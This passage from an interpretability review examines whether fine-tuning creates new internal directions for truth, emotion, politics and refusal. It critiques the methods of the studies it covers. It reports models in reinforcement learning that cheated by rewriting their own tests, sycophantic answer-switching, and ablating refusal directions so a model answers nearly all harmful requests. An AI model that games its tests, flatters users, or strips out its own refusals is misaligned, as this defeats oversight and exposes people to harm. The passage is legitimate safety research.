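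Fixing the list before looking at the tuned model limits such choices. It also helps to include concepts that should be unrelated to the behaviour, such as the language of the text, and to report how the share grows with the length of the list.

A sparse autoencoder might seem to settle which concepts to include, because it learns a dictionary of features from the activations. The trouble is that these dictionaries are usually overcomplete, meaning that they have more features than the residual stream has dimensions. Three arrows drawn in a plane at 120° to each other already show what goes wrong. Any vector in the plane is a combination of two of them. Likewise, any 4,096 linearly independent features span a 4,096-dimensional stream. The projection onto their span then leaves every vector as it was, and

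$$a(v)=1\quad\text{for every direction } v,$$

random ones included. A dictionary trained only on the base model would "contain" a direction that tuning had invented from nothing. The statement that refusal lies within existing features is then true but empty.

The alignment share is informative only if the number of features is limited. Let $a_s(v)$ be the largest alignment share that any $s$ features from the dictionary can achieve for a direction $v$. A direction close to a few old features reaches a high share with a small $s$, while an unrelated one needs hundreds or thousands of features.

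Even then, $s/d$ is the wrong baseline, because the features are chosen by a search for the best matches. In a dictionary of 65,536 random directions in 4,096 dimensions, the best single match for a random target would account for about 0.5% of the target's squared length, roughly twenty times the $1/4096$ expected without a search. The best twenty together would account for roughly 7%, compared with 0.5% for twenty chosen at random. A fair baseline would come from running the same search, with the same limit on the number of features, over random directions that follow the covariance of the activations.

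### What each score can and cannot show

Geometry can show that information is present without showing that the model uses it. Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026), in *Arithmetic in the Wild*, studied how Llama 3.1 8B works out which month comes six months after August. The model adds six and eight to get fourteen, with the same mechanism it uses for ordinary sums, and then converts fourteen to February. It represents the months around a circle but does not find the answer by moving along that circle. In the study by Liu and colleagues, how much worse one medical error was than another could be read from the activations of all four models, but predictions shifted correctly as this changed in only two of twelve combinations of model and wording.

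Subspaces with equal energy can also differ in their effect on behaviour. Ponkshe and colleagues found subspaces of weight changes that kept no more energy than random ones of the same size but affected behaviour more. Testing whether tuning changed a direction's effect therefore requires intervening on the activations.

| Score | What it can show | What it cannot show | What to compare it with |
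|---|---|---|---|
| Cosine between models | Whether the two models' directions for the same contrast point the same way | Whether a turned direction uses new axes or old concepts in new proportions; any change in strength | Split-half agreement as a ceiling; covariance-matched random directions as a floor |
| Alignment share | How much of a direction lies within the listed concepts | Whether the rest is new, noisy or merely missing from the list; anything at all for a full overcomplete dictionary | $k/d$ as a minimum; the concepts' fraction of centred energy; the base direction's own share |
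| Principal angles | How far two whole subspaces overlap | Whether a separate subspace holds a new concept or an old one that moved | Angles between random subspaces of the same size and covariance |
| Uncentred energy | How large the activations are along an axis, including any constant offset | Whether texts differ more along the axis | Centred energy on the same texts |
| Centred energy | How much texts differ along an axis | Whether the concept causes the difference; whether later layers respond to it | Gap between group averages, relative to the variation within groups |
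| Purity | Whether one listed concept dominates the part inside the subspace | How much lies outside; whether the dominant concept is the same in both models | Random directions with the same list of concepts |

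## Concepts that keep their direction: truth, emotion and politics

Researchers have tested truth most fully, both by comparing directions across the base and tuned models and by pushing activations along them. It is also the clearest case of a concept that tuning leaves largely unchanged. The evidence on emotions is narrower because it concerns how emotion concepts are positioned relative to one another. Tam's claim about partisan politics, that tuning kept a political axis but disconnected it from the text, is only partly supported.

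### Truth

Du and colleagues used sets of short, unambiguous statements about, for example, which country a city is in or what a Spanish word means in English. They computed the truth direction by difference in means at the last token of each statement, in layer 12 of Llama 3.1 8B and layer 13 of Mistral 7B. According to their appendix, they gave the models bare statements at this step and used the four worked examples only for steering, although the main text describes examples at both steps.

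They then applied the base model's direction to the tuned model's activations to classify statements. Each time, they found the direction on five sets of statements and tested it on the sixth, so the vocabulary of one subject could not produce a high score. On the cities set, the base model's direction classified 95.91% of statements correctly in the tuned Llama, compared with 94.65% for the tuned model's own direction. Averaged over all six sets, the base model's direction scored 93.2% and the tuned model's own scored 92.7%.

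| Statements | Accuracy in tuned Llama, own direction | Accuracy in tuned Llama, base direction | Steering effect, own direction | Steering effect, base direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cities | 94.65% | 95.91% | 0.88 | 0.90 |
| Spanish words | 95.18% | 98.94% | 0.84 | 0.81 |
| Inventors | 88.73% | 92.18% | 0.71 | 0.72 |
| Animal classes | 98.75% | 96.46% | 0.79 | 0.83 |
| Element symbols | 96.18% | 95.13% | 0.73 | 0.77 |
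| Scientific facts | 82.47% | 80.86% | 0.62 | 0.66 |

In Mistral, the base model's direction scored between 0.2 points lower and 4.7 points higher than the tuned model's own. A Llama model tuned only with SFT gave similar results.

For the steering columns, the researchers asked the model whether a statement was true, added the direction to its activations in layers 8 to 12 (or subtracted it), and measured the probability of "TRUE" minus the probability of "FALSE". The effect is the fraction of the possible change in this difference that steering achieved. If steering moves a false statement from −0.6 to 0.84, it covers 1.44 of the 1.6 between −0.6 and the maximum of 1, an effect of 0.90. The base model's direction has an average effect of 0.74 in the base Llama and 0.78 in the tuned one. Tuning therefore added no new truth direction that these tests can detect, and it barely changed how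 the later layers respond to the existing one.

These probes also pick up more than wording. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026), a study of baselines for probes, tried to predict truth from word sequences alone and did little better than chance on most of the standard datasets. A classifier trained on the wording of statements about cities scored 0.50 on negated Spanish translations, while published probes on two Llama 2 models scored 0.96 and 0.99.

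#### How far a direction can turn unnoticed

A probe can transfer from a base model to its tuned version even if the concept's direction has moved. In *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, Tsatsos (2026) trained probes for unsafe requests on four base models and applied them unchanged to the tuned versions. The direction from safe to unsafe requests had rotated by 17° to 34°, but the probes' AUC changed by at most 0.027 on the main test set.

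Suppose the two kinds of request form round clouds of equal spread. A probe at an angle $\theta$ to the best direction then keeps a fraction $\cos\theta$ of the distance between them. For Llama 3.1 8B the angle was 24°, which keeps 91%. The tuned model's own probe had an AUC of 0.948. This corresponds to a distance $d'$ of 2.30 standard deviations, by the formula $d'=\sqrt2\,\Phi^{-1}(\text{AUC})$, where $\Phi$ is the normal distribution function. Cutting that distance by 9% would lower the AUC to 0.931, and the base model's probe scored 0.925.

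A moderate turn has just as little effect on steering, because a vector turned by 24° still pushes 91% as far along the original direction. The high cosines that Du and colleagues report between their truth directions rule out a large turn, but a turn of 20° would still leave a cosine of 0.94. A "preserved" direction here is therefore one that stays close enough to the original to work. Tsatsos also built 38 control directions from labels unrelated to safety, such as whether a request begins with "How". In reasoning models trained from the same base models, most of these turned about as far as the safety direction, so a moderate turn need not be specific to the concept.

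A plain cosine can also exaggerate a change, by counting parts of a direction along which texts barely differ. Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, weight the comparison by the covariance $\Sigma$ of the activations:

$$\cos_\Sigma(v,w)=\frac{v^{\top}\Sigma w}{\sqrt{v^{\top}\Sigma v}\,\sqrt{w^{\top}\Sigma w}}.$$

Across pairs of truth datasets, this score explained 98% of the variation in how well a probe trained on one set worked on the other, compared with 56% for the ordinary cosine.

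#### Where the result stops

The same study found that tuning does shift how models represent one kind of falsehood, the sycophantic lie. Ying and colleagues collected cases in which a model answered a science question, then switched after reading that a self-described expert preferred another answer. A probe trained on ordinary truths detected these lies with an AUC of 0.74 in the base versions of two Llama models, but only 0.62 in the tuned 70-billion-parameter version and 0.59 in the tuned 8-billion-parameter version. Because the examples are a model's own changed answers, the base and tuned versions may have been tested on different texts, which could explain part of the drop. Still, a stable direction for plain facts doesn't guarantee that every form of truthfulness is stable.

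The prompt also affects the truth direction. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) finds that, for simple factual recall, adding an instruction to judge whether a statement is correct makes the direction in early and middle layers nearly perpendicular to the one found without the instruction. Tuning appears to turn the direction much less. The directions in base and tuned models agree when the prompts match, so a comparison that changed both the prompt and the model could easily miss the agreement.

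*Interpretability Is Not Model-Specific* (2026) offers weaker support, because its method first learns a map from one model's activations to another's. When the data used to fit the map included examples of the task, probes for truthfulness and sentiment transferred both ways between base models and their tuned versions. A learned map can undo a rotation, so this shows that both models encode the information, but not that they encode it along the same direction. Probes for correct answers on ARC, a set of school science questions, transferred poorly into base models.

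### Stored facts

To judge whether Paris is in France, a model has to retrieve a fact as well as represent its truth. Du and colleagues located this retrieval by patching, or copying an activation from one run of the model into another. They ran the model on a true statement, such as "The city of Paris is in France", and on a false one that put Seattle in France. Then they reran the false statement, replacing its activation at one layer and token with the one from the true statement. If the answer moved towards "TRUE", that position carried the relevant knowledge.

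The city, the country and the last token were the positions that mattered in both base and tuned models. For Llama, the base and tuned models' maps of the effect at every layer and token correlated at 0.98 or higher. The maps are coarse because the researchers set every value in the lower half of the range to zero, so the correlation mainly shows that the same few positions matter in both models.

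They also patched between models. Activations from the base model almost always worked in the tuned one, while activations from the tuned model often failed in the base. They conclude that tuning keeps the base model's knowledge representations and develops new ones alongside them. (For refusal directions the asymmetry runs the other way.)

The first half of that conclusion is well supported, but the second half has another possible explanation. Patching replaces the entire activation, including any constant shift that tuning adds for all texts, and the base model's later layers never learned to handle such a shift. The patch could therefore fail even if both models represented the fact in the same way. Subtracting the average difference between the models' activations before patching would help distinguish these explanations.

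### Emotions

*Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model* (Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues, 2026) studied internal representations of emotion concepts in Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. *Shared Emotion Geometry Across Small Language Models* (Jeong, 2026) looked for such representations in six families of open models with 1 to 8 billion parameters, using a base and a tuned version of each.

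Jeong gave each model short third-person passages that evoked one of 21 states, including "blissful", "hostile" and "neutral". Jeong averaged the last-token activations for each state and subtracted the average over all 21. Jeong then computed the cosine similarity between each pair of the resulting vectors. The 210 similarities show, for example, whether "afraid" is closer to "anxious" than to "sad". To compare two models, Jeong calculated the rank correlation between their lists of similarities.

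Tuning hardly changed which emotions resemble which in these five model families. The correlation between base and tuned versions was 0.985 for Mistral 7B, 0.975 for Qwen 2.5 1.5B, 0.950 for Llama 3.1 8B, 0.922 for SmolLM2 1.7B and 0.918 for Llama 3.2 3B.

The correlation compares similarities between the vectors, so it can be high even if their directions changed. If tuning rotated all 21 vectors together into a part of the space that the base model never used, every similarity would remain the same and the correlation would be 1. The tuned versions of Llama 3.2 3B and Llama 3.1 8B correlate at 0.919, although their residual streams have 3,072 and 4,096 entries and so can't share directions. Across the ten pairings of tuned models from the five families, the average correlation is 0.834. Much of the agreement between a base model and its tuned version therefore also occurs between different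 language models, presumably because they learned from similar text.

The method of measurement can matter far more than tuning. Jeong took emotion vectors from the tuned Mistral both while it was reading passages and while it was generating text, and the two sets of similarities correlated at only 0.091. The correlation for the tuned Llama 3.1 was 0.355. The stability result holds for models reading about emotions but may not extend to models expressing them.

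#### The Gemma exception

In the sixth family, Gemma-3 1B, the base and tuned versions correlate at 0.190. Jeong suggests that tuning reorganises emotion concepts only where pretraining has not organised them, but presents this as a hypothesis because it rests on one model.

The measurement of the base model may be faulty. At the chosen layer, its activations on unrelated neutral sentences had an average cosine of 0.997, so they nearly all pointed the same way and left little room for differences among emotions. The base model's similarities also correlated at only about 0.2 with those of every other model, as one would expect from noise. From about layer 12 of 26 onward, the base model's 16-bit calculations returned no usable values. For each model, Jeong chose the layer that best separated the emotions, which was layer 9 in the base Gemma and layer 15 in the tuned one. But the base model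 had no usable values at layer 15, so this failure could explain part of the apparent move.

The description "immature" also fits the base model poorly. Jeong defines an immature representation partly by low variation among the 210 similarities, but the base Gemma has the highest variation of all twelve models, 0.333 compared with 0.165 after tuning. Researchers should repeat the measurement at higher numerical precision before theorizing about why tuning changed this model.

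Castillo, Torres Yévenes and Lanas (2026), in *From Direction to Magnitude*, report a possible exception in another Gemma pair, Gemma-4-E4B. They gave each model a system prompt that specified an identity and compared its activations with those under a generic assistant prompt. In the base model, the activations under the two prompts differed in direction ($p=0.002$). In the tuned model, they did not differ significantly in direction ($p=0.439$), but they did when the measure also included magnitude ($p=0.042$). However, the models were writing their own text, and in a control with fixed text, the prompt accounted for only about 30% of one of the signals. The rest may reflect what each model wrote.

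#### Opposite compliance, similar emotions

Jeong also compared two tuned models that comply in opposite ways. Qwen 2.5 1.5B abandoned a correct answer in eight of ten scenarios with five rounds of user pushback, and scored 0.61 for obeying format instructions. Llama 3.2 3B gave way in two of the ten and scored 0.85 on format. Yet their emotion similarities correlate at 0.813, close to the average of 0.834 for such pairs and within the range of 0.742 to 0.919.

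So models can differ in compliance without differing in how they arrange emotion concepts. The test doesn't identify the source of the difference in compliance. It compares one pair of models from different families and includes no base model. It also doesn't measure how strongly each emotion is active. Two models could arrange fear and calm identically, yet an insistent user could cause much more activity along the "anxious" direction in one of them.

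### A partisan axis

*The Neutral Mask* (Tam) examines the strength of a concept as well as its direction. It uses a partisan axis from an earlier paper, *The Amplifying Mirror* (Tam, 2026), which recorded the activations of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on 190,491 tweets by members of Congress. Tam trained a logistic regression, a classifier that learns one weight per coordinate, to tell the parties apart from these activations. At layer 18, it reached an AUC of 0.935. A text's partisan score is its projection onto the classifier's weights, positive for Republican and negative for Democratic.

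The later study gives both models 84 unfinished sentences about contested issues, history, science and everyday matters such as cooking a steak. The base model's scores range from −0.500 to 1.253, with a standard deviation of 0.235. The tuned model's scores range from −0.011 to 0.388, with a standard deviation of 0.07. The base model's highest score is for "The Heritage Foundation promotes", which it continues in the voice of that conservative think tank. The tuned model instead describes the organisation and lists its positions.

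Tam then used a sparse autoencoder with 32,768 features, which represents each activation with 64 of them. Across all prompts, the base model activated 706 different features and the tuned model 244. On a given prompt, the two models shared only about 18 of their 64 features. She read the tweets that activated features most strongly and identified five features that represent policy content, such as attacks on President Biden or advocacy of progressive legislation. These fired occasionally in the base model and never in the tuned one.

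Finally, Tam added feature directions to the layer-18 activations while the models wrote. The base model called federal diversity programmes "a joke" when pushed along the anti-Biden feature and a moral imperative when pushed along the progressive feature. The tuned model gave a neutral description both times. Tam bases her claim that these features no longer affect the text after tuning on this contrast.

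#### Is the spread really narrower?

Fitting the axis to the tuned model biases the comparison toward this result. The difference in means between the parties' tweets gives an AUC of only 0.715 at the same layer, so much of the classifier's accuracy comes from weights that cancel out other variation in the tuned model's activations. Those weights were not fitted to cancel variation in the base model, so its scores could spread more widely for reasons unrelated to politics. Fitting a second axis on the base model and comparing both models along it would test this.

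Prompt format may also contribute. Tam does not state which token's activations she read or whether the tuned model received its chat template. Several of the tuned model's replies restart the sentence instead of continuing it, as a chat model does when it answers a message. A chat template ends with the same tokens for every prompt, so activations read there could look more alike on every topic.

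One unusual prompt, the Heritage Foundation sentence, accounts for about 29% of the variance in the base model's scores, but that prompt alone does not explain the gap. Without it, the standard deviation would still be about 0.20, nearly three times the tuned model's.

#### What the silent features show

The autoencoder learned its features from the tuned model's activations on tweets, and Tam labelled the policy features by the tweets that activated them. So the tuned model can still activate all five. They did not activate on these 84 prompts, but that does not show that tuning switched them off.

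Their activity in the base model was limited as well. The anti-Biden feature fired on the Heritage Foundation prompt. A feature labelled as social-justice advocacy fired on six prompts, including ones about a healthy breakfast, retirement savings and buying a car. The drop from 706 features to 244 is also hard to interpret, because the autoencoder was not trained on the base model's activations. It always activates 64 features, so a poor fit could spread those activations over more of the dictionary.

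The tuned model's average score, 0.169, is on the Republican side although its text is neutral. Tam splits this average into a constant from the autoencoder (0.114, or 68%), the features (0.041) and an error term (0.013). Most of the feature part comes from a feature for formal writing with numbered points, which Republican tweets used more often. She is right that this Republican-side average doesn't indicate a conservative lean. But the constant reflects where congressional tweets lie on the axis and would be the same for any text in either model. It equals 113% of the base model's average of 0.101, so the 68% is weak evidence of what tuning did.

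#### Is the path to the text severed?

Tam reports that steering shifted the partisan score equally in both models, and takes this as evidence that the tuned model's representations still respond. The equality follows from the definition of the score. Adding $\alpha$ times a unit feature direction $d$ to an activation $h$ changes its projection onto the axis $\omega$ by

$$(h+\alpha d)\cdot\omega-h\cdot\omega=\alpha\,(d\cdot\omega).$$

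The activation cancels out, so the shift would be identical in any two networks, even if one had random weights. The reported sizes are also not quite consistent. For the formal-writing feature, a stated alignment of 0.027 and a push of 6 should give a shift of 0.16, but the reported shift is 0.44.

The text is better evidence, since the same push along the anti-Biden feature changed what the base model wrote but left the tuned model's text neutral, even though it moved the score by 1.46, about 20 times the standard deviation of the tuned model's scores. This does not show that tuning disconnected the model's political representation from its text. In the earlier study, Tam pushed the same tuned model along the whole partisan axis, by 15% to 30% of the activation's length, and the political slant of the text changed with the direction of the push. The model completed "Medicare for All would"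 with praise for comprehensive and equitable coverage when pushed one way, and with "a nightmare for taxpayers" when pushed the other.

The evidence supports a narrower claim than the paper's conclusion. The tuned model still represents party differences, and pushing it along the full axis still changes its text. Two policy directions learned from the tuned model also produce partisan writing in the base model, which suggests that pretraining had already linked those directions to partisan writing. Pushing along them has much less effect on the tuned model, although the evidence for this is sample outputs from 12 prompts, not a measured rate of partisan text. The narrower spread of scores is plausible but unproven until someone repeats the test with an axis from the base model.

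*Whose Side Are You On?* (2026) provides independent evidence of the change in behaviour itself. It compares models' political stances using politicians' social media posts, and finds that neutral answers rose after tuning from 0% to 11.4% in Llama 3.1 8B, from 3.1% to 22.1% in Gemma-3-12B and from 5.1% to 16.2% in Qwen2.5-14B.

### Reinforcement learning on code

In *From Rebound to Remedy*, Wu and Tang (2026) measured how far concept directions move during reinforcement learning. They trained two small models on programming problems and rewarded them when their code compiled and passed its tests. In one condition the models could also rewrite the tests, and both learned to cheat that way. Before and after training, Wu and Tang computed directions for taking shortcuts, deception and awareness of being evaluated, each from 60 pairs of everyday sentences unrelated to code. For all three concepts,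 the cosine between the old and new directions was at least 0.99, even in the models that had learned to cheat.

The reward came from running code, so this was not reinforcement learning from human feedback. The starting models, Phi-4-mini-instruct and Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, were already tuned, so the result does not cover the change from a base model to an assistant. Reinforcement learning of this kind may also change activations very little. In a preliminary check on other models, Tsatsos found cosines of at least 0.9998 between whole activations before and after reinforcement learning alone, and excluded those models from the main study because they had changed too little to test a probe.

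The shortcut direction did not change as cheating spread, but activity along it rose. This activity separated cheating from honest attempts with an AUC of 0.97, compared with 0.51 to 0.57 for control directions such as formality. The rise looks like redistribution, but some or all of it could come from the different text the models were writing by then. Code that rewrites its own tests might score high on the shortcut direction in the original model too. Running the original model on the cheating attempts would show how much of the rise came from a change in the network.

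## Refusal, the strongest case for a new direction

If tuning adds a new direction anywhere, refusal is a likely place to find it. Representing truth, emotion and politics helps a model predict ordinary text during pretraining. Representing refusal is less obviously useful, because web pages contain plenty of lies and frightened people but few exchanges in which an assistant declines to explain how to build a bomb.

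*Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi, Obeso and colleagues, 2024) found that one direction governs refusal in 13 open chat models of up to 72 billion parameters. This direction is the difference in means between harmful and harmless requests. However, *Behavior Beyond Text* (2026), which studies models that can call software tools, finds that such a direction governs refusal in Command-R and, more weakly, in Mistral and Llama, but not in the Qwen and Gemma models it tests. The 2024 result still gave researchers a specific direction to look for in base models.

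### The transfer test in Llama 3.1

Du and colleagues computed a refusal direction in three 8-billion-parameter models: the Llama 3.1 base model, Meta's Instruct version, and an SFT model that the Allen Institute for AI trained from the same base on its Tülu 3 data. For each model, they contrasted 128 harmful requests with 128 harmless instructions. The base model's direction had a very low cosine similarity with each tuned model's direction.

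They then added the directions to the models' activations while the models answered 100 new harmless instructions. The refusal score is the fraction of answers that open with a stock phrase such as "I'm sorry" or "As an AI".

| Model that received the direction | No direction added | Base direction | SFT direction | Instruct direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 0.01 | 0.59 | not reported | not reported |
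| SFT | 0.01 | 0.85 | 1.00 | not reported |
| Instruct | 0.00 | 0.08 | 0.98 | 1.00 |

The bottom row is the main evidence for a new direction. The Instruct model refused every harmless instruction when steered with its own refusal direction, but only 8% when steered with the base model's. For truth, the base model's direction had steered the Instruct model slightly better than the Instruct model's own direction did. The Instruct model normally refused 98% of harmful requests. Suppressing its own refusal direction cut this to 1%, while suppressing the base model's left it at 95%.

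The 0.85 in the middle row fits less well. The base model's direction made the SFT model refuse most harmless instructions, and it worked better there than in the base model. Du and colleagues suggest that the SFT model is more prone to refusing, and that the DPO stage behind the Instruct model may have reduced this tendency. But the Allen Institute trained the SFT model and Meta trained the Instruct model separately from the same base, each with its own data, so any difference between the two pipelines could explain the gap between 0.85 and 0.08.

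Two organisations tuned the same base model separately, and the refusal direction from one tuned model works almost perfectly in the other (0.98). This would be extremely unlikely if each had created a direction at random in a space of 4,096 dimensions. The base model may already have contained the direction, or training the same starting weights on similar examples of refusals may have pushed both models towards the same new one.

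Du and colleagues repeated the test on two other families and concluded that the base direction fails there too. Their results support this for Gemma 2 9B, where the tuned model refused 75% of harmless instructions under its own direction and 9% under the base model's. The results for Qwen 1.5 0.5B support it much less. The base direction induced refusals with a score of 0.27, compared with 0.68 for the tuned model's own direction. On harmful requests, suppressing the base direction lowered the tuned model's refusal score from 0.85 to 0.13, nearly as low as the 0.04 reached by suppressing its own direction. Qwen's base direction evidently contains much of what the tuned model uses to refuse.

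### Base models that already refuse

Base models refuse some harmful requests even without fine-tuning. In *Base LLMs refuse too*, Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024) tested the then-common assumption that models learn to refuse only during fine-tuning. They gave 100 harmful requests to three base models and their chat versions. The base models refused 48% on average and the chat models 90%. Both groups refused only about 3% of harmless requests, so the base models were not simply declining everything.

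They also took the refusal direction from the chat model and applied it to the base model. In Gemma 2 9B and Qwen 1.5 0.5B, adding it increased refusals, and suppressing it nearly eliminated the refusals the base model already produced. They conclude that tuning reinforced an existing mechanism in these two models.

The suppression result is the stronger of the two because it involves refusals that the base model produces without steering. It shows that the model was already using something along that direction. A direction that makes a base model write "I'm sorry" when added might only raise the scores of those words in the later layers, even if the model had never used it to decline a request.

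One objection is that these models' training data already contained chatbot refusals, since developers trained both models after ChatGPT's release. Readers commenting on the report added that Google had filtered unsafe text out of Gemma 2's pretraining data, and that the data for Qwen2, the successor to Qwen 1.5, included synthetic text and instruction examples.

LLaMA 1 7B provides a check, because its web data predates ChatGPT's release in November 2022. It also refused about half of the harmful requests, but its refusals were short and blunt, while those of its chat version, Vicuna, were long and moralising. Directions from the base model often produced what Kissane and colleagues call "incompetent refusals", in which the model says it doesn't understand or can't help. Suppressing a single direction had little effect on the base model's refusals. Here tuning seems to have built something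 at least partly different. However, LLaMA 1 is also a weaker model that sometimes just repeats the request, which could explain some of these results.

Another check used Pythia 12B, which was trained on a public collection of text. It refused 13% of harmful requests when the prompt labelled the two speakers "User" and "Assistant". With Vicuna's introductory text, which describes a helpful and polite AI assistant, it refused 100%, again with many incompetent refusals. One reader suggested that a base model predicts what the character in the text would do, and would predict fewer scruples from a "henchman" than from an "assistant". A base model's refusal rate therefore depends partly on the prompt. Du and colleagues measured 21% for the Llama 3.1 base model with a similar bare "User" and "Assistant" format, and a more descriptive prompt might have produced a much higher figure.

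These incompetent refusals also make the 0.85 harder to interpret. Du and colleagues' list of refusal phrases includes "I don't" and "I am not", so an answer that begins "I don't understand" counts as a refusal. Some of the refusals induced by the base direction may have been confusion. Reading a sample of the answers would settle this.

### How a weak behaviour gives a poor direction

If a base model refuses only 21% of harmful requests, any refusal signal in its activations will be hard to measure. Suppose a refused request shifts the activation by a distance of 1 along some refusal direction and an answered request doesn't shift it at all. The average shift over the harmful set is then 0.21 in the base model and 0.98 in the Instruct model. The sampling error isn't proportionally smaller in the base model, because it depends on the number of texts and on how much their activations vary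 in other respects.

Write $s_b$ and $s_t$ for the two average shifts and $\varepsilon$ for the typical length of the sampling error, and suppose that both models share exactly the same true direction. If the errors are independent, the expected cosine between the two estimates is roughly

$$\cos\approx\frac{s_b}{\sqrt{s_b^2+\varepsilon^2}}\cdot\frac{s_t}{\sqrt{s_t^2+\varepsilon^2}}.$$

Suppose the signal in the tuned model's estimate has nine times the squared length of the error. The estimate then has a cosine of 0.95 with the true direction. If the base model has the same error but a weaker signal, so that its estimate has a cosine of only 0.54 with the true direction, the two estimates have a cosine of about 0.51 with each other. A researcher could easily read this as a 59° turn, even though the true direction is the same in both models.

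More data would show whether the directions really differ. With four times as many requests, the same calculation gives a cosine of 0.78, while a real difference would persist. Split-half cosines would also help.

There is some evidence that the base direction in Llama 3.1 is a poor estimate. Suppressing it lowered the base model's own refusals only from 21% to 17%. A direction that barely controls refusal in the model it came from is not a fair test of whether another model inherited that model's mechanism. (Base refusal may also depend on several directions, as it seems to in LLaMA 1.)

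Noise can also explain why the refusal direction transfers better from the tuned model to the base model than the reverse, even if tuning created no new direction. The tuned model refuses so consistently that its direction is easy to estimate, and that estimate works in both models if both use the same direction. The estimate from the base model is noisier, so it works poorly in both.

Even without noise, refusal directions can differ and still have similar effects, as Braun's steering vectors did. Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026), in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, computed separate directions for 11 kinds of refusal or non-compliance, including refusals of hate speech, of professional advice and of questions too incomplete to answer. In the tuned Gemma 2 9B, the cosines between them were typically 0.4 to 0.6, and several pairs were close to perpendicular. Yet adding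 any of the 11 had nearly the same effect on how often the model refused harmful and harmless requests. The refusals differed in style, with some directions producing appeals to policy and others requests for missing information.

Joad and colleagues also found that these directions are not fully interchangeable. After they suppressed the direction for safety refusals, the model still declined about 30% to 50% of incomplete, ambiguous or otherwise unanswerable requests. So directions that cause refusals equally well can differ in which refusals depend on them. The 0.08 in Llama 3.1 is a difference in effect, which is better evidence of change than the low cosine, but it still depends on how good the base direction was.

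### Harmful topics and refusing behaviour

The other weakness of the comparison lies in the texts, because the difference in means between harmful and harmless requests mixes topic with refusal.

In the same example, harmful topics might also add a shift of 0.5 along a second direction, perpendicular to the refusal direction and identical in the two models. The measured differences, as (refusal, topic), would then be (0.21, 0.5) in the base model and (0.98, 0.5) in the tuned one. Refusal would account for 15% of the squared length of the measured difference in the base model and 79% in the tuned model, so most of the base model's "refusal direction" would represent the topic of the request.

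This would explain much of the transfer results without any new direction. Adding the base model's difference to the Instruct model pushes it only about a fifth as far along the refusal direction as its own difference would. If it takes a larger push than that to make the Instruct model refuse, it will answer normally, while an SFT model with a lower threshold would refuse. Suppressing the base model's direction would leave most of the refusal signal intact.

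It doesn't explain the very low cosine, though. The two vectors above have a cosine of 0.76. In general, if both components keep their directions and only the refusal shift grows, the cosine cannot fall below

$$\frac{2\sqrt{s_b s_t}}{s_b+s_t},$$

which is also 0.76 for shifts of 0.21 and 0.98. The shared topic component keeps the two directions together. A much lower value needs something more, which could be sampling error, a real turn or a flaw in the comparison.

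#### Where the model represents harm and refusal

Contrasting harmful with harmless requests may have a flaw of this sort. In *LLMs encode harmfulness and refusal separately*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) found that the result depends on which token's activations one reads. They examined cases where tuned models refused a harmless request or answered a harmful one. At the last token of the request, the activations for harmful requests that the model went on to answer resembled those for other harmful requests. At the last token of the whole prompt, after the markers that the chat template adds, they resembled those for harmless requests that the model answered. So the activations mainly reflect harm at the first position and whether the model is about to refuse at the second. In Llama 2, the directions from the two positions have a cosine of only about 0.1.

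Both directions cause refusals when added, so Zhao and colleagues needed another test to separate them. They followed each request with a question about whether it could cause harm, and told the model to answer "Certainly" if so and "No" if not. "No", which sounds like a refusal, therefore meant that the request was harmless. For a request about baking a cake, adding the harmfulness direction changed the answer from "No" to "Certainly", while adding the refusal direction left it at "No". For a request about making a bomb, adding the refusal direction changed the correct "Certainly" to "No". The refusal direction pushes the model towards words of refusal, even when using them means labelling a harmful request as harmless.

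This may help explain the low cosine between the base and Instruct directions in Llama 3.1. Du and colleagues chose the most effective token position separately for each model, and used a chat template for the tuned models and a plain format for the base model. The base direction seems to come from at or near the end of the request, where tuned models mainly represent harm, while the Instruct direction comes from the template that follows. They may therefore have compared a harmfulness direction in the base model with a refusal direction in the Instruct model, and those can be nearly perpendicular even within a single model.

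How much this explains is uncertain, because the gap between the harmfulness and refusal directions varies with depth. *HARC* (Chua, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found that in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct the two directions are most similar a little over a third of the way through the network and close to perpendicular only in late layers. Du and colleagues took their directions from near the depth of greatest similarity, so the change of position probably accounts for less of the low cosine than it would in Llama 2.

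A difference in layer or token position also can't explain the result for Gemma 2 9B. Du and colleagues used the same layer and the same position, counted from the end of the prompt, for the base and tuned models, but the base direction still induced few refusals in the tuned model. In this respect, Gemma is better evidence of a real change than Llama, although its two prompt formats ended in different tokens.

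Tsatsos's probes for unsafe requests showed that the harmfulness direction mostly persists through tuning, so the model did not have to learn from tuning which requests are dangerous. *How Alignment and Jailbreak Work* (2024) similarly proposed that early layers use ethical concepts from pretraining to separate malicious from normal inputs, and that alignment adds an association in the middle layers between this classification and the first words of a refusal or an affirmative answer.

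### Refusing for lack of knowledge

Models also refuse harmless questions that they can't answer, such as questions about a basketball player who doesn't exist. Comparing these refusals with safety refusals separates refusing from harm.

Son, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals*, built 213 sets of four prompts that share a topic and format. One prompt asks for something the model cannot know, such as the phone number of a fictional person. Another asks for something it should not provide, such as the number of a real private individual. The other two are controls, each differing from one of these by a small edit, that the model should answer normally. They kept only sets on which all six models refused the first two prompts and answered the controls. Matching the prompts this way removes most of the differences in subject and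 wording that separate a list of crimes from a list of household questions.

The refusal directions for safety and for lack of knowledge, each the average difference between refused prompts and their controls, had cosines of 0.70 to 0.79 at the layer where they agreed best. If each direction is a shared part plus a perpendicular part of its own, the cosine equals the shared part's fraction of the squared length. About 70% to 79% of the safety direction's squared length would then come from a part that can't represent harm, because it is also present when the model refuses for lack of knowledge. These figures are high because they come from the best layer, but they suggest that with well-matched prompts the measured direction mostly represents refusal.

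The overlap was less symmetrical when Son and colleagues trained classifiers. A classifier trained to separate safety refusals from their controls was also 80% to 86% accurate on knowledge refusals. One trained on knowledge refusals was only 58% to 63% accurate on safety refusals, not far above the 50% expected from guessing. Knowledge refusals must therefore involve much that safety refusals lack.

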